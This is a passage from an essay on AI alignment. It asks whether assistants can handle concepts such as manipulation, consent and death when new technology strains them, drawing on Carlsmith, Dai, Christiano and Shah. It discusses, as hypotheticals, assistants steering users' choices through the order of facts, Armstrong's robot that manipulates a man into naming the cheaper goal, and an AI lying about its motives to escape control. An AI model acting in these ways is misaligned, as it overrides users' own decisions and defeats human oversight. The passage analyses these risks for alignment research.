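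For assistants, Carlsmith's reply seems right about most requests. Someone who asks for a polite letter to a landlord will take the first decent draft, and even ten drafts would rarely include a borderline case of any concept in the request. The exceptions are tasks that aim to increase a number, such as sales, sign-ups, votes or hours of use. A company that tries thousands of messages on its customers and keeps the most successful can reach borderline cases even with a mediocre AI system, because it finds those messages largely through customers' responses. Such tasks may be a small share of requests, but each can affect millions of people who did not ask for the assistant's help.

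### Informing and steering

Carlsmith expects highly capable AI systems to strain the concept of manipulation all the time. Brainwashing clearly counts as manipulation, but cases such as emotional rhetoric are less clear, and people have never had to be very exact about them. He expects these systems to become much better at predicting and controlling how people respond than parents are with children or advertisers are with consumers. Even a system that sincerely tried to avoid manipulating anyone would then face questions about what counts as manipulation that people have never settled.

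Suppose Nadia asks her assistant, "Help me decide whether to move back home to be near my mother, but let it be my own decision." A friend could tell her the relevant facts. An assistant that has read years of her messages might be able to predict that she will move if it begins with her mother's health and stay if it begins with her job. Both sets of facts are true and relevant, and the assistant has to begin with one.

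Nadia probably never had to distinguish so finely between informing and steering. The friend didn't know where the facts would lead, so telling her the truth left the decision to her. The assistant can tell her only the truth and still, in effect, choose where she will live. It could order the facts at random, but then chance would decide. It could also tell her what it predicts. She might be grateful, or she might do the opposite out of annoyance, and the assistant might have predicted that too.

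Many people in Nadia's position would be satisfied with one of these solutions and could still use the concept of "my own decision". The concept breaks down for people who, after hearing how the assistant works, feel both that they chose freely and that the assistant chose for them.

Carlsmith sees three obstacles to asking the user, all of which apply to manipulation: complexity, lack of time and the effect of the question's wording. To illustrate complexity, he imagines a superintelligent system deciding whether an exchange between a person and a million bots, conducted through a very complex data structure, counts as manipulation.

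The wording can have this effect in a much simpler case. If Nadia's assistant asks, "Do you mind if I begin with your mother's health?", it brings up her mother's health first, before she can object. Asking general questions in advance, such as whether she wants arguments on both sides, would probably solve many everyday cases, but it wouldn't help much if the assistant could predict her answers to those questions too.

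A rough estimate shows how much this one concept could matter. About 49% of ChatGPT messages in the 2025 usage study asked for information or advice. Suppose that one in 100 of these concerned a decision that the assistant could foreseeably change by its choice of words, and that in one in 100 of those the user couldn't say whether the influence was fair, even after discussing it. Both shares are invented. The rate of breakdown would then be

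$$0.49 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.000049$$

or about one message in 20,000. At 4.4 billion messages a day, that is roughly 216,000 cases. A rate above one in 100,000 is hard to believe for today's companions, replicas and agents, so influence alone could produce five times more cases than that without any new device reaching users. Today's assistants may not predict individuals well enough to make the first share anywhere near one in 100. Unlike uploading, though, this depends only on better software and more knowledge of the user.

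The true rate would be hard to measure. An experimenter can ask people for their opinions before and after they talk to a chatbot and count how many change their minds. But that count would include people who learned something, people whom the chatbot manipulated, and people like Nadia, for whom it is unclear which happened. It would also miss anyone whom the chatbot manipulated into keeping an opinion its owner wanted them to hold.

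Wei Dai has pointed out that it is easier to train an AI system to change people's values than to train one to protect them from manipulation. A developer can easily check whether people's values have changed, but protecting them requires some way to tell manipulation from useful discussion. An assistant that blocked every outside message would also stop its user from learning from other people. Dai expects people who are sure of their values and don't want to learn any more to be the easiest to protect, because they would lose the least from such blocking.

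Carlsmith also thinks the question of manipulation is more urgent than, say, how to govern the settlement of space. People may be able to leave the space question until they have better AI to help them, but if they leave the manipulation question that long, the systems advising them will already be able to manipulate them.

### How much of the world does human judgement cover?

Dai extends the worry from one concept to human judgement as a whole. Machine learning systems often fail on inputs unlike their training data, and on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often very slightly, to cause a mistake. Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be free of similar weaknesses.

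Dai once thought of these weaknesses as something like software bugs, which cause bad behaviour in rare edge cases. The comparison with machine learning led Dai to the bleaker view that people judge sensibly only within a small, hard-to-define region of possible situations, and often judge badly all around it.

If the failures are isolated bugs, people can move into new situations and rarely encounter one. But if judgement is reliable only in a small range of situations, the failure rate depends mainly on whether people stay within that range.

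The region could be small even if nothing about a situation seems very strange. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a person's judgement is reliable only if each of 100 features of a situation falls within the familiar 90% of its range, and that the features vary independently. Then only $0.9^{100}$ of possible situations, or about one in 38,000, fall in the region. But nearly all of a person's days resemble earlier days, so even a tiny region can contain almost every situation they meet.

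Dai worries that AI would move people out of it, even if the AI systems were trying to help. They could give people so much power, or put them in such unfamiliar circumstances, that their moral development couldn't keep up. They could offer entertainment far harder to resist than today's games and social media. An assistant that tries to find out what its user likes most could, in effect, be searching for adversarial examples, just as the search for consent found the late-night messages.

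Several researchers questioned the comparison when Dai published it. One replied that people can reason explicitly about a problem, which should help them notice when their quick reactions are unreliable. Such reasoning has carried over well to environments that are nothing like the one humans evolved in, whereas adversarial examples in current machine learning are failures on inputs very close to the training data. The researcher still agreed on balance that some arguments are probably wrong and extremely persuasive.

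Another agreed that people behave badly on some inputs but thought the analogy to security flaws in machine learning was too loose to help much, because the human problem and its possible solutions are quite different. To this critic, Dai's point seemed to add little to the basic claim that people can go wrong. The two disagreed only mildly about how important and tractable the problem was compared with others, including intent alignment.

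A third commenter asked how a person's values could be wrong about an alien situation if those values are the only standard. Someone who has no preference between two futures they can't understand may simply be indifferent. This is a fair objection to counting every strange case as a breakdown, but it doesn't apply to Nadia, who cares very much whether the decision is hers and can't tell if it is.

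The success of explicit reasoning is the best evidence against Dai's picture. People whose ancestors lived in small bands now run hospitals and stock exchanges, and most of their concepts have survived the change. But those environments changed slowly enough for people to argue about the changes, and nobody had selected the environments because they mislead people. The model law on brain death, for example, came about 25 years after the first ventilator cases. The record is therefore reassuring about new situations that people meet gradually, but much less so about situations that a search process selects because of how people respond to them.

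It isn't obvious whether people should trust instinct or reflection in such a situation. A commenter on a related post by Dai considered reflection dangerous and gut instinct the safeguard. On this view, if someone's grand theory of society implies that a whole class of people has to die, they should trust their instinct that this is wrong. Dai thinks that instinct and reasoning can check each other, and that people feel confused when the two disagree. An assistant could treat that confusion as a sign to slow down.

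The check fails if the same message persuades both. In machine learning, an adversarial example that fools one model often fools others too, so a vote among several models gives little protection. Dai doubts that the human check would hold up against much stronger optimisation than people can apply to each other, and cites cults and conspiracy theories as cases where that check has already failed. Most people who meet a cult recruiter walk away, but the recruiter has only a few approaches to try and can't rehearse them on a model of each listener.

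## Can intent alignment set these cases aside?

An intent-aligned assistant can sincerely try to help its user without knowing how "die" or "my own decision" applies to a case nobody has faced before. Researchers could first work on making assistants try to help, and leave broken concepts to other people or for later. Whether that is wise depends mostly on what happens in the meantime.

### What a century of philosophical mistakes might cost

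Paul Christiano defended this division of labour in a reply to Wei Dai, in the comments on Stuart Armstrong's post *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (2016). He thought people should treat controlling AI and improving philosophical reasoning as separate problems. His tentative view was that the total loss from philosophical error would be "modest over the next subjective century", meaning roughly as much thought and change as a century contains at the ordinary pace, however long it takes by the calendar. He was disagreeing with people who had argued that advanced AI would lock in whatever philosophical answers it started with, so humanity must answer a wide range of philosophical questions before building it.

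Christiano put rough numbers on this view in the comments on *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*. Dai had brought up the mathematician John von Neumann, who wanted the United States to press its advantage while it alone had nuclear weapons. Whether that would have been right depends partly on moral questions that were unsettled at the time, and a wrong answer could have done great harm. Christiano accepted the example. He guessed that gaps in the best available understanding reduce the value of the future by 1–2% per doubling, presumably of the economy, but described this figure as very made up.

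The post itself uses a doubling time of 20 years, which puts five doublings in a century. The loss over a century is then between

$$1 - 0.99^5 \approx 5\% \quad\text{and}\quad 1 - 0.98^5 \approx 10\%$$

If AI fits a century of change into ten calendar years, as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, all five doublings happen within a decade:

| Calendar time | Loss at the ordinary pace | Loss at a century of change per decade |
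|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.5–1% | 5–10% |
| 20 years | 1–2% | 10–18% |
| 30 years | 1.5–3% | 14–26% |

Christiano anticipated this, writing that "measured in wall-clock time this is going to become a problem fast". He was nevertheless more concerned about AI risk itself, from which he expected a loss of 10–20%. But by his own figures, philosophical mistakes over twenty fast-moving years would cause nearly as large a loss.

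The table also assumes that a century of change causes the same loss however quickly it happens. That would be reasonable if everyone also thought ten times as fast, but judges, voters and users won't. Christiano allowed for this by adding another 1–2%, guessing that AI would create about one doubling's worth more philosophical trouble than it helped to solve. If the economy doubled five times in a decade while philosophy advanced by only half a doubling, as it does in an ordinary decade, the gap would be 4.5 doublings and the extra loss 4.5–9%. AI would presumably do some of the philosophy, so the real gap should be smaller, but one doubling looks optimistic if MacAskill and Moorhouse are right about the pace.

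A percentage of the value of the future is also a poor guide to what happens to users. If Ana's assistant gives her savings to the wrong person, her daughter may lose her place at university, but the value of the future as a whole is practically unchanged. Christiano's estimate also leaves out harm from people who act on worse ideas than the best available. Dai worried that AI would increase this harm by letting people do more damage with mistaken ideas or by making their mistakes permanent. Christiano agreed that this could be a large problem but considered it a separate one. Designers of assistants can't easily separate the two, because an assistant acts for whoever is using it, and few users have read any philosophy of personal identity.

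### Leaving it to people with better AI

*The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (Dai, 2019) argues that a good long-term future depends on getting many hard philosophical questions right, and it lists five ways this could happen. For example, people could answer the questions before they build advanced AI, understand philosophical reasoning well enough to program it into AI, or have AI learn it from them. They could also agree to halt technological progress after AI arrives and think about the questions for thousands or even millions of years.

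Intent alignment best fits the remaining route. AI systems would be corrigible, meaning they accept correction and leave their users in control, and enough users would care about philosophy to get the answers eventually. This works only if ignorance doesn't cause a disaster in the meantime. Dai thinks something would probably go wrong on each of the five routes.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, was most optimistic about the corrigible route. He thought that if people have AI that helps them and stays under their control, they can use it to work on the hard questions, which should then be easier than they are now. Carlsmith would similarly start by building AI systems that don't go rogue and that do work that needs only a roughly human grasp of concepts, then use them to find out how to handle the delicate cases. He argues that people need to take the next few steps well but don't have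 to know where the whole path leads.

One of the tools he suggests for the delicate cases is whole brain emulation, as a way of getting more and better human thinking. This would be an awkward way to postpone Ana's problem, because people would have to create emulations to get help with the concepts that emulations break, such as "me" and "die". The volunteers for the first scans would have to decide whether they expected to survive before that help was available.

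A commenter with a background in physics gave a more encouraging precedent. Soviet physicists rejected an approach to quantum theory for years because of a mathematical flaw called the Landau pole. Others kept working on it, and their theory of electromagnetism became the most precise in physics, though the flaw is still there. Perhaps people can also make AI safe without first resolving every philosophical difficulty. The comparison is partly fair, but physicists could trust a flawed theory because experiments kept confirming its predictions, whereas no experiment would show Ana's assistant that it had paid the right person.

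It is also unclear how much better AI would help with a question like Ana's. One philosopher who now works on AI safety imagines assistants that map every position on a question, the serious objections to each, the replies to those objections, and so on. Human philosophers spend whole careers filling in small parts of such a map. Dai replied that the map grows exponentially and that people who have read the same literature still reach different conclusions. The philosophers who answered the PhilPapers survey already knew more of the map than most people ever will, and they split roughly two to one on whether uploading is death. Reading the map might help Ana discover that she had a settled view after all. If it left her torn, the assistant still wouldn't know whom to pay.

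Deferral also requires users to be willing to wait. Suppose Ana asks her assistant to book the scan, and it suggests that she first work out whether she would regard the emulation as herself. A rival assistant offers her an appointment on Tuesday. If enough customers prefer the rival, the cautious company will have to copy it or lose them. Dai raised this problem with Shah, arguing that competition between providers would push AI systems to satisfy users' risky demands, so the users themselves would have to be careful. A few companies could agree to withhold some choices from everyone, but then smaller groups might build or leak the technology and sell what the big companies refused to.

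Shah hoped that most of the power would stay with the people who oversee AI systems. Users could hurt themselves, but governments and other institutions would stop them from seriously harming everyone else. This is a reasonable standard for protecting civilization, but it doesn't protect Ana, because the person she may hurt is herself. Dai also thought that letting companies overrule their users would give those companies tremendous and corrupting power, and Shah agreed that this was a problem.

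### Would philosophy fall further behind?

How long people can safely wait depends on whether technology advances faster than philosophy. In the discussion under Armstrong's post, Dai expected AI to help first with the activities that people understand best in mathematical terms, such as scientific computing, chess and finding proofs. Dai expected moral philosophy to come near the end, because people don't understand what they are doing when they work out their values and don't know how to recognise a correct result.

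Shah once agreed but became doubtful after separating two claims. The first is that technology will advance faster than philosophy after AI arrives. That may well be true, but technology already does so. Showing that AI makes the problem worse requires the second claim, that the gap would grow faster with AI than without it.

Shah gave some reasons to doubt that it would. If AI development resembles the evolution and upbringing that produced people, AI's strengths may resemble human ones, which would leave the balance unchanged. Other animals manage a little technology and no philosophy, so humans may be only just capable of philosophy, and a smarter system might have more room to improve at it. Much of philosophy is also already online as text, whereas new technology needs slow experiments that produce little data. Shah described the intuitions about room for improvement as extremely fragile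 and probably wrong.

Dai replied that there is far more scientific and engineering writing than philosophical writing, and that scientists can check results against the world. Developers can train an AI system hard on engineering because they can correct it when bridges fall down. A system trained equally hard on philosophy could go "off the rails" without anyone noticing, since people would have no independent way to tell whether it was helping or misleading them. Companies will also spend more on technical ability as long as customers pay more for it. Shah accepted the point about checking in the case where AI works on the two subjects directly. If AI has to work indirectly, for example by helping people to reason, Shah thought the point was a reason for pessimism about understanding philosophical reasoning, but not for expecting AI to favour technology over philosophy.

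Evidence from 2026 supports parts of both positions. AI has proved famous conjectures in mathematics, where computers can check each step, as Dai would have predicted. But many scientists report that their bottleneck has moved to experiments, which is the delay Shah had in mind. That bottleneck will delay artificial wombs and brain scanners much more than it delays arguments about them. Digital replicas and persuasive software don't need a laboratory, so Dai's worry is more convincing for the concepts that technology will probably strain first.

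Even if AI made philosophers ten times as productive, people might not repair concepts ten times as fast, because they would still have to agree on the repairs. The deadlock over the legal definition of death showed that disagreement can hold up a repair.

### Can the assistant just ask?

An assistant that doesn't know what its user means can ask, as a good human assistant would. But Dai cautions that in a fast-moving world there may be a great many questions, and some of them may change the user's values.

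The number of questions could rise quickly. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions a day for its user, one in 500 depends on a concept that has become doubtful, and the agent asks the user about each of those. It would ask two questions a day. If doubtful cases became ten times as common and the agent made ten times as many decisions, it would ask 200 a day. At two minutes each, answering them would take the user nearly seven hours. The agent could ask broader questions, but a broad answer such as "only do things I'd have consented to" contains the same doubtful words.

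Shah was less worried about questions that change people's values, because AI isn't the source of that problem. People could be corrupted by the same questions if they thought of them on their own. Users who care about this could tell the assistant, and it could hold back the dangerous questions until it had helped them develop a theory of which ones were dangerous. That is a good plan when no decision has to be made in the meantime. But Ana's daughter needs her fees by Friday, so if the assistant holds back the question, Ana has to pay or refuse without an answer to it.

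Armstrong's post is about a more technical version of this problem. The "IRL" in its title stands for inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI system infers a person's goals from what the person does. Armstrong feared that a system able to predict and manipulate people would get them to confirm whichever goal was easiest to achieve. In one of his examples, a robot has to deliver something to a man's home or his office, and the trip to the office uses more energy. If its designers define the man's preference as whatever he says when the robot asks, the robot will make him say "home" if it can.

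Christiano replied that sensible designers would instead treat the man's preference as a fact that existed before the robot acted, and his words as evidence of it. Words the robot forces out of him are not evidence, so the robot gains nothing by forcing them.

This is a good answer for the delivery, because the man presumably knows where he wants it. It depends on there being an earlier preference to find, however, and in a concept breakdown there isn't one. Suppose Ana's assistant starts with a probability $p$ that she regards an emulation of her as herself. It knows that if it describes the scan gently she will say yes, whether or not that was her view beforehand. By Bayes' rule, the probability after she says yes is

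$$\frac{1 \times p}{1 \times p + 1 \times (1 - p)} = p$$

The assistant has learned nothing from her yes. If it treats that yes as settling the matter, it has in effect chosen her answer by choosing its words. Asking her again with a brutal description would be more useful, because if she then said no, the assistant would learn that her concept had broken down. It could then show her both answers and invite her to decide. She might well decide, but she would be making up her mind at that point, and the assistant would still have to choose words to describe the choice to her.

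Dai wants a way to undo the damage when questions change people for the worse. One idea is an AI system that works out what idealised versions of its users would think, and later uses this to reverse any corruption. Dai expects that changes that happen before such a system takes over would probably remain. The system also might not help Ana, since a calmer and better-informed Ana might be just as torn.

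### Do borderline cases matter less?

Carlsmith's argument that doubtful cases often matter less is convincing for a self-replicating pattern in a computer simulation, because the pattern is worth little on either reading of "alive". What matters in general is how much the value changes from one reading to the other, and a case can be just as borderline and still have a great deal riding on it:

| Borderline case | If the word applies | If it doesn't |
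|---|---|---|
| Is the simulated pattern alive? | It has little of what people value in life | It has little of what people value in life |
| Would the emulation be Ana? | She gets decades more of her life | She dies on the day of the scan |
| Once there are two emulations, is either of them Ana? | Her memories and character continue | Her memories and character continue |

The last row assumes that Parfit was right about what matters in survival. If he was, Carlsmith's argument works well for copying, because the two descriptions of the outcome differ only in ways that Ana had no reason to care about, although the difference may still matter a lot to a bank.

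The scan is different. As Williams pointed out, a borderline case leaves Ana no definite outcome to hope for or fear. Even if she knows all the facts, they support both "this is everything I wanted" and "this is the end of me". The case is borderline because her living brain is gone but her memories survive, and she can't say which of these she cares about. An assistant that treated her question as minor because it was borderline would be assuming an answer to it.

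Carlsmith wrote only that borderline cases can often matter less, so Ana's case isn't a counterexample. His point also fits several cases that assistants already face. Dev never spoke to his sister about Christmas, so his agent's "promise" lacks some of what makes breaking a promise wrong, and he would probably do less harm by staying home than if he had given his word. Ruth's chats with her assistant may lack some of what she wanted from friends, but the argument is weaker here because on her bad days she thinks they have all of it. The argument fails most clearly for questions about the user's own survival, which are rare now because nobody can yet upload a person.

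### Common mistakes and permanent ones

Rarity would justify ignoring a kind of case only if the harm from each one were limited. If $n$ is the number of requests in a day, $r$ the share that go wrong in a particular way, and $c$ the cost of each mistake, the expected loss is

$$L = n \times r \times c$$

This example uses the earlier illustration's figure of five billion requests a day and two invented mistakes. In the first, an agent makes a promise that its user doesn't feel bound by, and putting it right takes an apology and about £20. In the second, an assistant arranges a destructive procedure, such as a scan, based on a meaning of "consent" or "survive" that the user had never settled on. We value the loss of a life at £10 million.

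| | Agent's promise | Destructive procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of requests | One in 100,000 | One in a billion |
| Cases a day | 50,000 | 5 |
| Cost of each | £20 | £10 million |
| Expected loss a day | £1 million | £50 million |

The second mistake is 10,000 times rarer than the first but causes 50 times the total loss. The two losses would be equal if the second mistake happened once in 50 billion requests, or about 37 times a year worldwide. A usage study based on a million messages a month couldn't distinguish a rate of one in a billion from one in 50 billion, or either rate from zero. So a finding that such cases are too rare to measure wouldn't show that the total loss from them is small.

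Money may also be the wrong measure for a procedure that nobody can reverse. The calculation also leaves out that some mistakes are easier to learn from than others. If an agent annoys fifty thousand users a day, they will complain, and the company will change it within weeks. It is harder to notice that someone shouldn't have agreed to a destructive scan, because that person can't complain and any emulation will probably report that everything went well.

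For humanity as a whole, Carlsmith sets a much higher bar. People constantly get philosophical questions wrong and carry on, and he expects this to continue after transformative AI, sometimes with considerable harm. In his account, a mistake becomes existential only if it leads people more or less permanently down the wrong path. That could happen if they lock in a wrong answer or leave it uncorrected for too long, or if AI systems make important policy while being far too confident in one of several competing views. His examples include early decisions about settling space or governing the world after AGI, and AI systems that follow a mistaken theory of rational choice when they negotiate or come into conflict. His main example is manipulation, a problem he worries can't wait for better AI, though some of the others might.

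By this standard, most cases that assistants meet today aren't existential, and neither is Ana's, though it is final for her. Carlsmith also points out that we don't need subtle philosophy to see that the most dangerous things an AI system could do, such as killing everyone or lying about its motives to escape control, are undesirable. This is probably the best reason for researchers to work on intent alignment first. They can try to prevent those disasters while the meaning of "die" is still unclear for uploaded people, because it is clear when an AI system kills someone in the ordinary way.

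Many small decisions could still add up to a permanent one. Scanning might become cheap, and all the large assistants, trained on similar data, might describe it to users as moving to a new home. Over a few decades, most people might accept. If uploading is death rather than survival, most of humanity would then have died, and the emulations who replaced them would sincerely remember having made a good decision. The remaining humans could object, but they would be a minority arguing against billions of apparent witnesses. On the chip and scanner estimates discussed earlier, this could not happen for a long time, so people have time to prepare. They would need to do so before scans became popular, because people normally rely on the testimony of those who went first, and the emulations would say they had survived whether or not the original people had.

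### What would an assistant have to understand?

The plan to leave hard questions for later assumes that AI systems will be good at philosophy by then. A useful distinction between two kinds of philosophical competence comes from an online discussion about the tradeoffs of making AI safe. *Weak philosophical competence* is skill at reasoning about complex questions that have empirical answers but can't be tested yet, where clear thinking leads to better predictions. *Strong philosophical competence* covers all philosophical questions, including ones about the foundations of ethics that don't seem to have empirical answers.

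The writer who proposed the distinction expects AI systems to acquire a good deal of the weak kind before they become strongly superintelligent. Developers will want it because it is useful for many tasks, and they can train for it by setting problems whose answers they know but the AI system doesn't, then keeping the training methods that do best. The writer was still fairly worried that the strong kind wouldn't follow. Another participant gave only a 30% or 40% chance that, without special effort from its developers, a superintelligent and intent-aligned AI would be competent enough at philosophy to avoid causing an existential catastrophe through philosophical mistakes.

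On this account, weak competence is enough for the work of aligning later AI systems. It is hard to predict whether a new system would do something that well-informed users would find terrible, but the question is about what would happen and how people would react. The other participant wasn't entirely reassured, because particle physics and the science of consciousness also fit the definition, and a system could be very good at both and still misjudge what people would find terrible.

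Much of what Ana's assistant needs is also of the weak kind. It needs facts about Ana, such as whether she would give the same answer to a gentle and a brutal description of the scan, and whether she would settle on one answer after a month of thinking about it. A system that predicts people well could recognise that "if I die" was likely to fail, perhaps on the day she first gave the instruction. A commenter on *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* expects science to take over some of the remaining questions, as it has taken over many subjects philosophers used to argue about, and gives consciousness as an example. If neuroscientists learned whether emulations have experiences, some people who now hesitate about uploading would have their answer.

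If someone were still torn after that, predicting more about her wouldn't help, and the assistant would have to choose between two readings with nothing about her to favor either. Only strong competence could justify that choice, and even that might not if there is no correct answer. Carlsmith thinks that ethics in particular may work this way. A superintelligent system would know how people tend to extend their concepts, and he is more concerned about whether it would be disposed to extend them as people would want. An intent-aligned assistant has the right disposition by definition. But in a breakdown, it wants to extend the concept as its user would, and she is torn between two ways of doing so.

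An intent-aligned assistant can often avoid choosing between readings of an instruction. Suppose a dying man told his assistant, "Don't let me die if there's any way to prevent it," but never considered whether having his brain preserved, in the hope that somebody could scan it decades later, would count as a way. He is now unconscious, and his brain will begin to decay soon after his heart stops, so the assistant can't wait for philosophers to settle the question. If he can afford preservation and had no objection to the procedure itself, the assistant can call the preservation company without a theory of personal identity. The call keeps both readings possible, because his family can still bury the brain next month, whereas nobody can change the outcome later if the assistant doesn't call.

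Ana could keep her question open in the opposite way, by putting off the scan as long as she was healthy. After the scan, her assistant has no equally safe choice about the university fees, because if it waits, the money won't reach the university by Friday. It could pass the decision to someone Ana had chosen, but only if it had noticed the problem early enough to ask her for a name.
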